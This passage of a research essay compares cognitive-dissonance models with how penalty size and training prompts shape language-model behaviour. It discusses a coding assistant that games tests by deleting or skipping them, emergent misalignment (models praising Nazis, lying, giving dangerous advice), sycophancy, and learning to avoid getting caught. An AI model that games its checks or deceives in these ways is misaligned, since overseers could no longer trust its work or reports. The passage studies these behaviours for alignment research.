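| No choice, with false test results | 0.87 (good results) | 0.31 (bad results) |

Mood shifted attitudes in the direction the model predicted. But each group had only 15 or 16 students, and the comparisons reached significance on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The model was originally meant to explain the low payment's advantage among students who were free to refuse, but that effect was only marginal even on a one-tailed test (p = 0.08). Jordens and Van Overwalle also replaced six students who had refused to write, which could have left the free-choice groups with people who minded the task less. Because they never gave good news to the well-paid or bad news to the badly paid, they couldn't rule out that the bad news was merely distracting.

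Their other experiment used the free-choice design with posters. Bad test results lowered students' ratings of both the poster they had chosen and the one they had rejected, as the model predicted. Research on mood also predicts this, because people in a bad mood tend to judge most things more harshly. Among students who received no test results, the ratings of the chosen and rejected posters didn't move significantly apart, so the experiment barely showed the usual effect of choosing.

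The evidence for the affect part of the model is therefore weak. The model also reproduces a difference between free and forced essay writers, but the replication across 39 laboratories did not find that difference, so reproducing it gives the model little support. The worked example needs no affect output, though, so cue competition between a toy and a threat doesn't depend on this part of the model.

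### Networks that settle instead

Other modellers thought that error correction was the wrong way to represent dissonance. Shultz and Lepper (1996), in *Cognitive dissonance reduction as constraint satisfaction*, built a network that moves towards consistency. Mark Lepper also ran the honesty experiment with the forbidden toy. Each belief or attitude is a pair of nodes, one for each end of a scale, such as liking and disliking the toy. Positive connections join beliefs that fit together, and negative connections join beliefs that clash. The network updates its nodes repeatedly until their activations fit the connections as well as they can. Some beliefs resist change more than others, so in the forbidden-toy case the child's liking for the toy changes more easily than their knowledge that they didn't play with it.

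Shultz and Lepper reported that their network matched the human data better than dissonance theory did in several cases. However, only the network's activations change, while its weights stay fixed. It can therefore reproduce an attitude change during the experiment, but not one that lasts until Freedman's test several weeks later. This seriously limits any comparison with training.

Read and Monroe (2007), in *Modeling Cognitive Dissonance Using a Recurrent Neural Network Model with Learning*, tried to combine settling with learning. They objected that activation in the delta-rule network runs only from causes to outcomes, so the network can't work back from an odd piece of behaviour to a new attitude. They argued that Van Overwalle and Jordens therefore had to enter the new feeling by hand, and showed only that the network could learn it.

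The objection is right for the forced essay writers, because the result depends on the values of −1 and 0 that the modellers chose for affect. The objection is less convincing for people who were free to refuse. For them, the modellers set affect to 0 at both levels of payment, so the difference in the writing weight comes from the errors. Freedman also measured whether children played with the toy, and for that outcome the only input the network needs is that the child obeyed.

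In Read and Monroe's own network, connections run in both directions between evaluations and behaviour. The network settles once with the inputs alone and once with the child's actual behaviour added, but it never receives the child's feelings as input. The learning rule then changes the weights to shrink the difference between the two states. After five rounds in which the child obeyed a mild threat, positive evaluation of the toy fell from 0.844 to 0.810 and negative evaluation rose from 0.123 to 0.167.

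So feedback about behaviour alone can change how a network evaluates the toy, but the change is small. Read and Monroe write that "play" ended up less active than "don't play", which would mean that the child left the toy alone. But their table gives activations of 0.675 for "play" and 0.284 for "don't play", so the network still favoured playing. They also report results after this training only for the mild threat, so the simulation doesn't show that a mild threat works better than a severe one, which is the defining claim of insufficient justification.

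### Whether this counts as self-explanation

One could object that the delta rule is itself a form of self-explanation. Van Overwalle and Jordens would have some sympathy with this. They designed the network to model how people attribute behaviour to causes, and its weights do divide the credit for obeying between the toy and the threat.

But the reply forces the objector to give up the other premise, so the objection about gradient descent still fails. If dividing an error among cues counts as explaining behaviour, then gradient descent explains behaviour, because it does exactly that. If it doesn't count, then the pattern can appear without any self-explanation.

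None of this shows how children's minds work. Neumann worries that Van Overwalle's approach explains so many findings with one mechanism that it may explain nothing in particular, and he doubts that a rule supported mainly by animal conditioning is enough to explain human thought. These are good reasons not to accept the network as a theory of how children think, but they matter less here, because one working example is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible.

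### What the modeller has to supply

The size of the effect, and sometimes whether the learner abstains, depends on how the modeller turns a threat into a number. If the mild threat has an activation of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the toy's final weight in the worked example drops from 0.79 to 0.44, and neither learner abstains once the threat is gone. If the mild threat is instead a separate cue, fully present, with a starting weight of 0.18, the first prediction and the error are the same as in the original example, but only half of the correction goes to the toy's weight, which ends at 0.41. In both versions, the learner still learns more about the toy under the mild threat than under the severe one.

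Matsumoto's model shows how much such choices can determine a result. He gave the mild threat a value of −0.2 and the severe threat −1.8, and added these to the child's evaluation of playing with the toy, which started at +1. The total can't go below −1. Under the severe threat it starts at −0.8, so the child's liking can fall by only 0.2. Under the mild threat it starts at 0.8 and the liking can fall by 1.8, so the chosen values ensured that the mild threat would reduce it more.

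Modellers can also tune a network to the data. On his university web page, Frank Van Overwalle describes a simulation program that can search automatically for the parameter values that best fit an experiment. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can produce a result, but a good fit found this way is weak evidence that the model is right.

Every version of the example also requires the threat to be an input. Without the threat cue, and with everything else the same, both learners start with a prediction of 0 and an error of 1 and end with a toy weight of 1, however angry the experimenter was. Cue competition therefore gives no reason to expect light and heavy training penalties to have different effects when the penalty never appears in the model's input.

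## What penalty size does when the model cannot see it

A penalty that never appears in the coding assistant's input can't compete with other cues for weight. Its size might still change how far training progresses, which solution it reaches, or how widely the resulting restraint applies.

### Multiplying the error

In the two-cue network, the closest equivalent to an unseen penalty is a constant that multiplies every error. If the constant is 5, each update changes the toy's and the threat's weights five times as much, but in the same proportion. Both weights still stop changing when the error reaches zero. The toy's weight ends at 0.05 after the severe threat and at 0.79 after the mild one, as before, so the constant produces no discounting.

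Without the threat cue, the toy's weight climbs from 0 towards 1, and the constant makes it climb faster. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight reaches 0.27 after three updates without the constant and 0.88 with it. A developer who stopped training there would find more restraint after the heavy penalty than after the light one, the opposite of what insufficient justification predicts. After 50 updates, both weights are within 0.01 of 1.

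A language model in reinforcement learning is harder to analyse because it samples from many possible outputs and has no fixed target. A penalty can change which mix of outputs scores best.

### Where training would end

Developers often want reinforcement learning to change a model no more than necessary. They therefore subtract a second quantity from the reward, the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

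average reward − (β × divergence from the starting model)

where β is a positive number that the developers choose. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point.

This problem has an exact solution. At the best set of probabilities, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the answer from that condition:

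final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results are divided by their total to make them add up to 1. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it for themselves. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that maximising the regularised reward is the same as moving the model as close as possible to this one target.

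Suppose an honest solution and one that deletes tests would earn the same reward if there were no penalty. The penalty then multiplies the odds of deletion by exp(−penalty ÷ β). If the assistant starts by deleting tests half the time, the odds are 1 to 1. A penalty equal to β reduces them to 0.37 to 1, a probability of 0.27, and a penalty of 5β reduces the probability to 0.007.

| Starting probability of deleting tests | After a penalty of β | After a penalty of 5β |
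|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.00007 |

So the end state does depend on penalty size here, unlike in the two-cue network, but a heavier penalty leaves less of the forbidden behaviour. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every output the starting model could produce keeps some probability, so no finite penalty removes the behaviour completely. The penalty also doesn't change the relative probabilities of permitted outputs. If the assistant was three times as likely to rewrite a function as to patch it, and both earn the same reward, it stays three times as likely at any penalty.

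Only the ratio of penalty to β matters in the formula, and β is often tiny. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, used 0.001 in their standard runs and note that other reasoning projects drop the β term. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, used 0.04. Even at 0.04, a penalty of 0.5 is 12.5 times β and cuts the odds of deletion to about four in a million. A penalty of 5 cuts them much further, but no developer could measure the difference.

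Without the KL term (β = 0), the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the objective of maximising average reward, which the KL term counteracts. Without that term, the optimal probability of deletion would be zero under any penalty that makes deletion score worse than some alternative, so the runs with penalties of 0.5 and 5 would share the same optimum.

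All of this applies only to the prompts used in training. The objective in the proof from *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) is an average over prompts, and each prompt has its own solution, so the model could do anything on a prompt that never occurs in training without changing the score. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one task will affect others, but the formula doesn't determine how. The boys in Freedman's experiment encountered the toy again weeks later with no threat in force, and the exact solution doesn't predict how a model would behave in the equivalent test.

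### Dividing the size away

Many developers never feed the raw penalty into the update. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer then gets an "advantage", the number that multiplies its update:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

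The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose two answers in a group of eight delete tests, and the rewards differ only because of the penalty. With a penalty of 1, six answers get a reward of 0 and two get −1. The average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the honest answers get an advantage of 0.58 and the violations get −1.73. With a penalty of 10, the average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so the penalty's size cancels out and the advantages are still 0.58 and −1.73.

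Under this algorithm, the effect of a penalty depends on how rare the violation is, not on the penalty's size. If only one of the eight answers deletes tests, it gets −2.65, and if four do, each gets −1. A developer who raises the penalty from 1 to 10, hoping to teach a stronger lesson, gets exactly the same training run.

The size of the penalty can still change the sign of the advantage. Suppose a task is so hard that all six honest answers fail and earn 0, while the two that delete tests pass and earn 1 minus the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, those two net 0.5, and GRPO gives them an advantage of +1.73. With a penalty of 5, they net −4 and get −1.73. The light penalty would therefore train the assistant to delete tests whenever it couldn't solve the problem. This is the counterpart of a mild warning that fails to keep the child off the toy. It doesn't involve attribution, but it is probably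 the most important practical effect of penalty size.

### When the size comes back

The cancellation is exact only when answers differ only in the penalty. Most training runs add several rewards together, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes how the reward with the largest scale dominates when GRPO divides the sum by a single standard deviation. Suppose a correct program earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Four of the eight answers are honest and correct, two are honest and wrong, and two pass by deleting tests.

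| Answer | Advantage with a penalty of 1 | Advantage with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Honest and wrong | −1.00 | 0.42 |
| Passes by deleting tests | −1.00 | −1.72 |

With the heavy penalty, training makes wrong answers more likely, because they score better than the violations. The gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 2 to about 0.24. A heavy penalty can crowd out the other things the developers wanted to teach, at least until the violations become rare.

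*GDPO* (2026) introduces a method that normalises each reward separately before adding them up. In the example, the advantages become 1.15, −1.15 and −1.15 with either penalty, before a final rescaling across the batch. A developer can still make the penalty count for more by giving it a larger weight in the sum, as *Decomposer* (2026) sets out, and this weight then has the effect that the raw penalty size used to have. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* points out that under this method even a reward that hardly varies, such as one for safety violations, can produce large advantages.

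Some variants of GRPO subtract the average but skip the division. The violations in the first group of eight then get −0.75 with a penalty of 1 and −7.5 with a penalty of 10, so the heavier penalty does push ten times as hard, but other parts of the training procedure reduce the difference. Clipping limits how much a model can learn from a single batch. With the setting of 0.2 that Zhu and colleagues used, a penalised word stops contributing once its probability has fallen by a fifth from its value when the model wrote it. Adam, the update rule that most developers of language models use, divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent slopes, so a constant that multiplies every slope largely cancels out.

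Size also matters if training ends early. A penalty that is still heavier after all these adjustments trains the model further in a fixed number of steps, as in the two-cue network. An experimenter who compared a light and a heavy penalty after, say, 200 steps could easily find that the heavy one generalised better simply because that model had learned more. Comparing the models at the same compliance rate would reduce this problem.

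### Penalties that run out

A penalty acts only on violations that the model produces, so it acts less often as training succeeds. If the assistant deletes tests in 1% of its answers, a group of eight contains no deletion 92% of the time. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Zhu and colleagues had to switch off the normalisation for this reason when they trained only on wrong answers, because every reward was −1 and normalising would have removed the signal.

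They regard the fading as an advantage. Once a model reliably avoids a mistake, penalties for that mistake stop changing it, which protects what it already does well. The fading also means that a heavier penalty adds less training than its size suggests, because violations become rare sooner and leave fewer occasions to apply it. If the penalty is the only reward, nothing rescales it, and the training steps are small, a penalty of 5 takes the model along the same average path as a penalty of 0.5 in a tenth of the steps.

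After that, neither penalty has any effect, and the learned weights stay the same unless other training changes them. In both runs, restraint outlasts the pressure in the situations that training covered, so internalisation in this thin sense requires neither a light penalty nor self-attribution.

The regularised optimum lowers the probability of every forbidden output, however rare, but a training run can only penalise outputs that the model produces during training. If no training task prompts a particular kind of cheating, the penalty for it never takes effect, whatever its size.

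### Where the removed probability goes

A model computes a score for each possible next word and turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities add up to 1, so making one word less likely makes others more likely. Zhu and colleagues worked out that a penalty lowers the score of the word the model chose and raises the score of every other word in proportion to its current probability.

Suppose that when a test fails, the assistant deletes it with probability 0.5, repairs the program with probability 0.4, and marks the test as "skipped" with probability 0.1. For simplicity, each action is a single word. After one penalty for deletion, the three scores change by −0.25, +0.20 and +0.05 times the step size. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.396, 0.497 and 0.107. Nearly all the probability lost by deletion has gone to repairing the program.

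If the starting probabilities of the two alternatives had been swapped, nearly all the probability lost by the forbidden behaviour would have gone to skipping the test, which is also cheating. A heavier penalty would multiply all three changes by the same factor, so it would not steer the model towards the honest option. The behaviour that replaces the forbidden one depends on what the model was already inclined to do next, and then on whether the scoring procedure catches that too.

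Zhu and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on 7,500 math problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used only the correct answers in some runs and only the wrong ones in others. They then measured how often the model solved a test problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
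|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with rewards cut to a tenth | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training with penalties alone improved the model almost as much as the full method did, and it didn't narrow the range of problems the model could solve. Training with rewards alone made the model repeat solutions it had already found, so it stopped solving some problems that it used to solve occasionally. The last row comes closest to an experiment on penalty size, because each penalty there counts ten times as much as a reward. On AIME 2025, a harder contest, the model trained with that mixture solved 56.7% of problems within 256 attempts, against 53.3% for penalties alone, a difference of one problem out of 30.

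These results suggest that the balance between rewards and penalties affects how much of its earlier variety a model keeps. They don't show the effect of changing only the penalty, and the training and tests were all in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues also worked mainly with Qwen models. They found that performance dropped after hundreds of steps of training on penalties alone, so the fading of the signal doesn't protect a model indefinitely.

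The choice of which mistakes to penalise may matter more than the size of the penalty. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which models learned much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. For the coding assistant, this would mean penalising subtle ways of gaming the tests as well as blatant ones.

### How size might still affect breadth

The exact results don't cover untrained tasks, so penalty size could still have an effect there. This could happen in several ways, not all of which favour the light penalty.

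Ideally, regularised training removes the forbidden outputs and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, but a network may be unable to represent that result. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when it can't, and the regularisation weight β is small, training will reach a solution that avoids violations even if it loses most of the variety in the model's outputs. Since only the ratio of the penalty to β matters, a large penalty should have the same effect as a small β.

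Suppose the network can reach only two solutions. In the first, the assistant works much as before but deletes tests in 2% of tasks, and its divergence from the starting model is 0.1. In the second, it never deletes tests because it now refuses to open the test folder at all, and its divergence is 2. The second solution scores better once the penalty exceeds 95β. If β is 0.04, that threshold is 3.8, so the run with a penalty of 0.5 would end in the first solution and the run with a penalty of 5 in the second. The numbers are invented and the prediction is only qualitative, but in this example the heavier penalty produces broader avoidance, probably broader than the developers want.

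A closer parallel to the children seems to be an experiment in which small and large violations changed different parts of a network. Barak and Loewenstein (2025), in *Two pathways to resolve relational inconsistencies*, gave networks pairs of images in which the shapes grew from left to right. One part of each network turned an image into a single number, its representation. The other part stored the expected difference between the two numbers. After 160 pairs, the experimenters reversed the rule so that the shapes shrank.

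A network can adapt to this by changing the expectation from "larger" to "smaller", or by keeping the expectation and changing the representation so that it measures smallness instead of size. Both work equally well on the task. Most networks changed the expectation when the difference in size was small and the representation when it was large. The switch came at about a third of the largest possible difference (0.34 ± 0.02).

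Barak and Loewenstein explain this with a simplified model in which the representation is a weight times the feature, and α is the difference between the two images. The slope for that weight contains a factor of α, and changing the weight changes the output in proportion to α again, so the representation adapts α² times as fast as the expectation. The one that adapts faster moves further toward the other. If the expectation starts at 1 and the represented difference at −1, they meet at (α² − 1) ÷ (α² + 1). For α = 0.5 that is −0.6, so the expectation changes sign, and for α = 2 it is +0.6, so the expectation keeps its sign.

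α is a difference between images that the network receives as input, so it resembles the strength of the threat cue more than a penalty that changes what the network expects when mild and provokes some workaround when severe. If one multiplies the whole loss by 10 instead, both parts adapt ten times as fast but still meet at the same point. Barak and Loewenstein didn't test either kind of network on a different task, so we can't say which change would carry over more widely. Their result does show that ordinary gradient descent can resolve small and large conflicts in different parts of the network when the conflict appears in the model's input.

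A heavy penalty that nothing rescales acts like a larger step, so it could change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. In the network with only the toy cue, a multiplier above 20 makes each correction overshoot by more than the original error, and the weight never settles. More generally, near a minimum of the loss, gradient descent settles only if the step size times the curvature is below 2. If a network has several solutions, training with large steps can't stay in the sharply curved ones and may end in a flatter one, which may rely on different input features.

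Researchers have long disputed whether flatter solutions generalise better. If they do, this would be another advantage of the heavy penalty. But the effect would be hard to attribute to the penalty itself, because a developer could get much the same result by raising the learning rate. The effect would last only while violations were frequent enough to cause large updates.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives the best argument for restraint in training. Byrnes considers a hypothetical "brain-like" AI with one learning process for facts and another that adjusts its desires to match a reward signal. The longer the second process runs, the better the desires fit the reward, including its mistakes. An AI rewarded for human approval might end up extorting it. Stopping the process sooner avoids some of this, but then the desires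 depend on what the AI happened to learn early on and on vague concepts that may generalize badly to new situations.

Byrnes gives a good reason to doubt that, by analogy, a light penalty would leave the coding assistant with a rough aversion to cheating, while a heavy one would refine it into an aversion to getting caught. That would require training to teach the intended lesson first and the loophole later. He thinks that "don't get caught being misleading" is no more complicated than "don't be misleading", and that a learner would probably pick up the former first, because people's annoyance comes directly from catching it. If he is right, a lighter penalty would leave the assistant with a weaker aversion to getting caught.

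His own examples limit particular updates in particular situations rather than making every update smaller. He suggests, for example, that people learn compassion around others and don't unlearn it when alone. He also considers the KL term in language-model training mostly unrelated to his argument, because it limits changes in behaviour and he is concerned with desires.

Penalty size would also matter more directly in the kind of AI that Byrnes describes. A process that learns to predict reward is trained to match the penalty, so it would come to value deleting a test at about −0.5 or −5, depending on the penalty, and that value would remain after the penalties stopped. If a new task then offered a gain of 2 for deleting tests, a planner that added up such values would delete them after the light penalty but not after the heavy one.

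## When the pressure is stated in the training prompt

An instruction or threat in the training prompt is part of the model's input, so unlike an unseen penalty, it can act as a cue. In the two-cue network, the toy's own weight changed little when the cue for obeying was strong. If language models work similarly, a behaviour learned under a strong instruction should fade more when the instruction is removed than the same behaviour learned under a weak one. Several research groups have found roughly this pattern, but they trained models to misbehave on request, which is quite different from training a model to hold back under threat.

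### The same code with an innocent reason

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with insecure code, which leaves a program open to attack. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. Afterwards the models behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. On eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", their fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

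They also trained models on a control dataset that had the same code, but with users who asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a computer security class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and found a misalignment rate near zero on the standard questions, though it rose to 7.1% when they reworded the questions to resemble the teaching requests.

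Because the answers were identical, the difference must come from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching requests explain the assistant's action without implying bad intentions. This closely resembles discounting, since the user's reason explains an action that would otherwise be attributed to the assistant's character. But the explanation may be simpler. A request for insecure code makes insecure code a likely output, and training on an output that is already likely changes the model little. One way to distinguish these explanations is to use a prompt that makes the bad output likely without excusing it.

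### Requesting the behaviour during training

Researchers have since done this with inoculation prompting. They fine-tune a model on examples of an unwanted behaviour with a prompt that asks for it, then remove the prompt. The model then shows the behaviour less than it would have if it had been trained without the prompt.

In the simplest demonstration, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without instructions, the model learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated questions. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out at test time, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When they instead used an instruction to capitalise, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

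The result also held in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With a test prompt that asked for concise answers, 75% of its answers were in capitalised English after training with the Spanish instruction. After training with the capitals instruction, 96% were in uncapitalised Spanish. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of either combination. Without the request to be concise, however, the share of answers in capitalised English fell from 75% to 35%.

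Tan and colleagues tested the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" against emergent misalignment on three datasets: the insecure code, examples of cheating at simple tasks, and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three produced some emergent misalignment without the instruction and much less with it. An instruction to be evil gives the assistant no innocent motive, so the good reason in the classroom control was probably not essential. Both prompts, however, make bad output less surprising.

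Tan and colleagues also checked whether any added text would do. One of their prompts described a model whose code often contains a subtle error, and this reduced emergent misalignment. A placebo prompt with very similar wording, but no mention of errors, did not. (Irrelevant prompts aren't always harmless controls, since Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, found that an arbitrary fixed prompt can also stop a trait from generalising.)

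The models that Tan and colleagues trained with the "evil" instruction lost most of their broad malice but still wrote insecure code when asked for ordinary code. Tan and colleagues think this may be because the instruction described the malice and not the insecure coding. They regard the classroom control as a case of inoculation partly because its models also kept writing insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested whether a model could learn something useful from flawed examples without picking up the flaw. They used four settings:

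- **Coding.** Every training solution passed the test shown in the task by returning the expected value, and didn't solve the problem. The instruction asked for code that works only on that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model ended up writing more correct solutions than before training, even though it had seen only cheating.
- **Restaurant reviews.** The model had to predict a review's score from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored lower. The test reversed this pattern. Telling the model about the pattern during training recovered most of the accuracy that it would otherwise have lost.
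- **Maths with a suggested answer.** The user proposed an answer that was always right in training, so the model learned to agree. Telling it to behave as if the user's answer was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later.
- **Replies on Reddit.** The training replies were persuasive but hostile. Instructions to be mean made the model less hostile afterwards, with no loss of persuasiveness.

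### Why an expected answer changes the model less

When a developer fine-tunes a model on example answers, the model gives a probability p to each word of the example, based on the prompt and the words before it. The loss for that word is −log p. The slope of this loss with respect to the word's score is −(1 − p), so the error that drives the update is

error on the chosen word = 1 − p

This has the same form as the error in the delta rule. The outcome is 1, because the word appeared, and p is the prediction.

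An instruction in the training prompt can block one habit and leave another. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.05 after an ordinary prompt, so the error is 0.95. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the error falls to 0.1 and the push on that word's score is 9.5 times weaker. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so capital letters remain about as surprising as before and the model still learns to use them.

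The difference persists after the first update. Suppose Spanish and English are the only options, and training continues until Spanish has a probability of 0.95. The gap between their scores has to change by 5.89 if Spanish starts at 0.05, but by only 0.75 if it starts at 0.9. The model trained with the instruction therefore reaches the same probability of Spanish with about an eighth of the change.

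A language model uses the same weights for every prompt. It doesn't have separate weights for the instruction and its general tendency to speak Spanish, whereas the two-cue network has one for the threat and another for the toy. But if training barely changes the language model's weights, its behaviour without the instruction should barely change either. Tan and colleagues tracked that behaviour in Qwen by measuring the probability of different answers under a neutral prompt at various points in training. When the training prompt included the Spanish instruction, the probability of capitalised English rose to near certainty, while that of uncapitalised Spanish soon levelled off.

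Both groups explain their results this way. Wichers and colleagues write in a summary of their work that a model that already cheats when told to doesn't need to learn cheating during training. This explanation doesn't involve the model drawing conclusions about itself. A written instruction may not be essential either, since Chen and colleagues (2025) reported similar protection from pushing a model's internal activations towards the unwanted behaviour during training.

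### What the strength of the prompt predicts

Wichers and colleagues turned the idea into an equation. They let the level of a behaviour be a number, such as the share of answers that contain it, and made two assumptions. One is that training brings the behaviour to the same final level whatever the training prompt, as long as that prompt is present. The other is that a fixed share of the change, k, carries over when the prompt is absent. It follows that

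level without the prompt after training = starting level + k × (trained level − level the prompt elicits before training)

The starting level is how often the untrained model shows the behaviour with no special prompt. The term in brackets is how much training still has to add when the prompt is present. If the prompt already elicits most of the behaviour, training has little to add, so little can carry over.

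The table gives some invented examples, with a starting level of 0.1, a trained level of 0.9 and k = 0.8.

| Level the prompt elicits before training | Left for training to add | Level without the prompt after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.06 |

After training with a weak prompt that elicits the behaviour 20% of the time, the model misbehaves in 66% of its answers once the prompt is removed, compared with 14% for a strong prompt that elicits it 85% of the time. In the last row, the prompt elicits more of the behaviour than the training examples contain, so training reduces it and the model ends up misbehaving less than it did before training. Wichers and colleagues saw one case like this.

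They checked the assumption about k with GPT-4.1 mini. The training answers combined two traits, such as playfulness and brevity, and the training prompt asked for one of them. They measured eight traits under each of four combinations of answers and prompts. The value of k was close to 1 in most cases and somewhat lower for the largest changes. This is encouraging, although the same model wrote the training answers, was trained on them and graded the results.

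The equation applies to good traits as well as bad ones, so a training prompt can also keep a model from learning a trait that is wanted. When the training answers were playful and brief, and the prompt asked for brevity, the model learned playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, a request for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the prompt had already elicited both.

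### How well the prediction holds

In each of their four settings, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly various prompts elicited the unwanted behaviour before training, then compared this with how well each prompt worked as an inoculation. The correlations were 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies and 0.57 for the maths problems. For coding, where they used a different model, Mixtral, they report a correlation of 0.57 in the main text and 0.60 beside the plot.

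These figures support the prediction, but less strongly than they appear to. The comparisons include neutral and irrelevant prompts as well as ones that asked for the behaviour, so part of each correlation comes from the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts rather than from differences in strength among the relevant ones. In the maths setting, prompts that elicited no extra agreement never worked, but three that elicited a lot didn't work well either. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective.

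A more direct comparison comes from the Reddit replies, where asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" response reduced later hostility more than asking for a "harassing" one. Tan and colleagues also found that prompts containing the word "malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" reduced it much less.

Two exceptions are harder to fit into the account. A single worked example of cheating elicited no cheating from Mixtral before training, yet it inoculated the model effectively. In Qwen 2, the main model in the coding experiment, none of the prompts elicited cheating before training, but some still worked as inoculations. Wichers and colleagues point out that this model had not yet learned to follow instructions. It may have learned to early in the fine-tuning, and the prompts would then have made the cheating expected. If so, a prompt's effect depends on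 how strongly it elicits the behaviour during training, which a measurement taken beforehand can miss.

Their preliminary experiments also suggest that inoculation can weaken with longer training. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. Whatever the cause, comparing strong and weak prompts at only one point in training could mislead an experimenter about how much of the difference lasts.

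*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested inoculation prompts of three strengths on three models with 6.9 billion weights each. Two of the models had learned from text selected to encourage good behaviour, and the third from unfiltered text. Emergent misalignment ranged from 6.6% to 7.3% without inoculation and from 0.2% to 0.3% with strong inoculation. Prompts that asked for the bad behaviour also worked better than placebo prompts, so a change of prompt between training and testing doesn't fully explain the reduction.

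### Less agreement without more correction

When inoculation suppresses a behaviour, another behaviour has to take its place. This matters in the maths setting because Wichers and colleagues counted how often the model confirmed a user's wrong answer, so a model could improve on this measure without ever giving the right answer.

*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the maths test to rule out shortcuts, then tried 16 prompts in each of two positions, with four training runs for each. Sycophancy here means affirming a user's false claim. Placing the prompt after the user's message reduced sycophancy by 20.9 percentage points on average, and by as much as 55.3 points for a single prompt. But the models corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of cases under every condition. Instead of agreeing, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping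 the user's wrong answer or reasoning.

As with penalties, blocking a bad habit doesn't teach the good one. In this experiment, a prompt's strength before training only weakly predicted its later effect, which casts some doubt on the 0.57 correlation that Wichers and colleagues found on a similar task.

One possible reason is that "sycophancy" covers several behaviours, such as praising the user, accepting the premise and repeating the answer. In the original experiments, prompts that asked the model to praise the user reduced later praise but not agreement. Arun Jose's *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (2026) suggests that a developer with only a general idea of what to prevent may do no better with inoculation than with other changes to training. A strong instruction seems to protect against the behaviour it describes, but less reliably against related behaviours.

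### When the model learns from its own outputs

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers that someone else has chosen. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model has to produce the behaviour before training can reward it.

Suppose cheating earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns 0. If the model cheats with probability p, and each instance of cheating produces an error of 1 − p, the average push towards cheating is p × (1 − p). When p is 0.05, the push is about 0.05, and when p is 0.9, it is 0.09. So a strong instruction to cheat makes the first push larger, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it made the push much smaller. With the instruction, the model still starts closer to cheating nearly all the time, so the total change should be smaller, but the model will also get there sooner.

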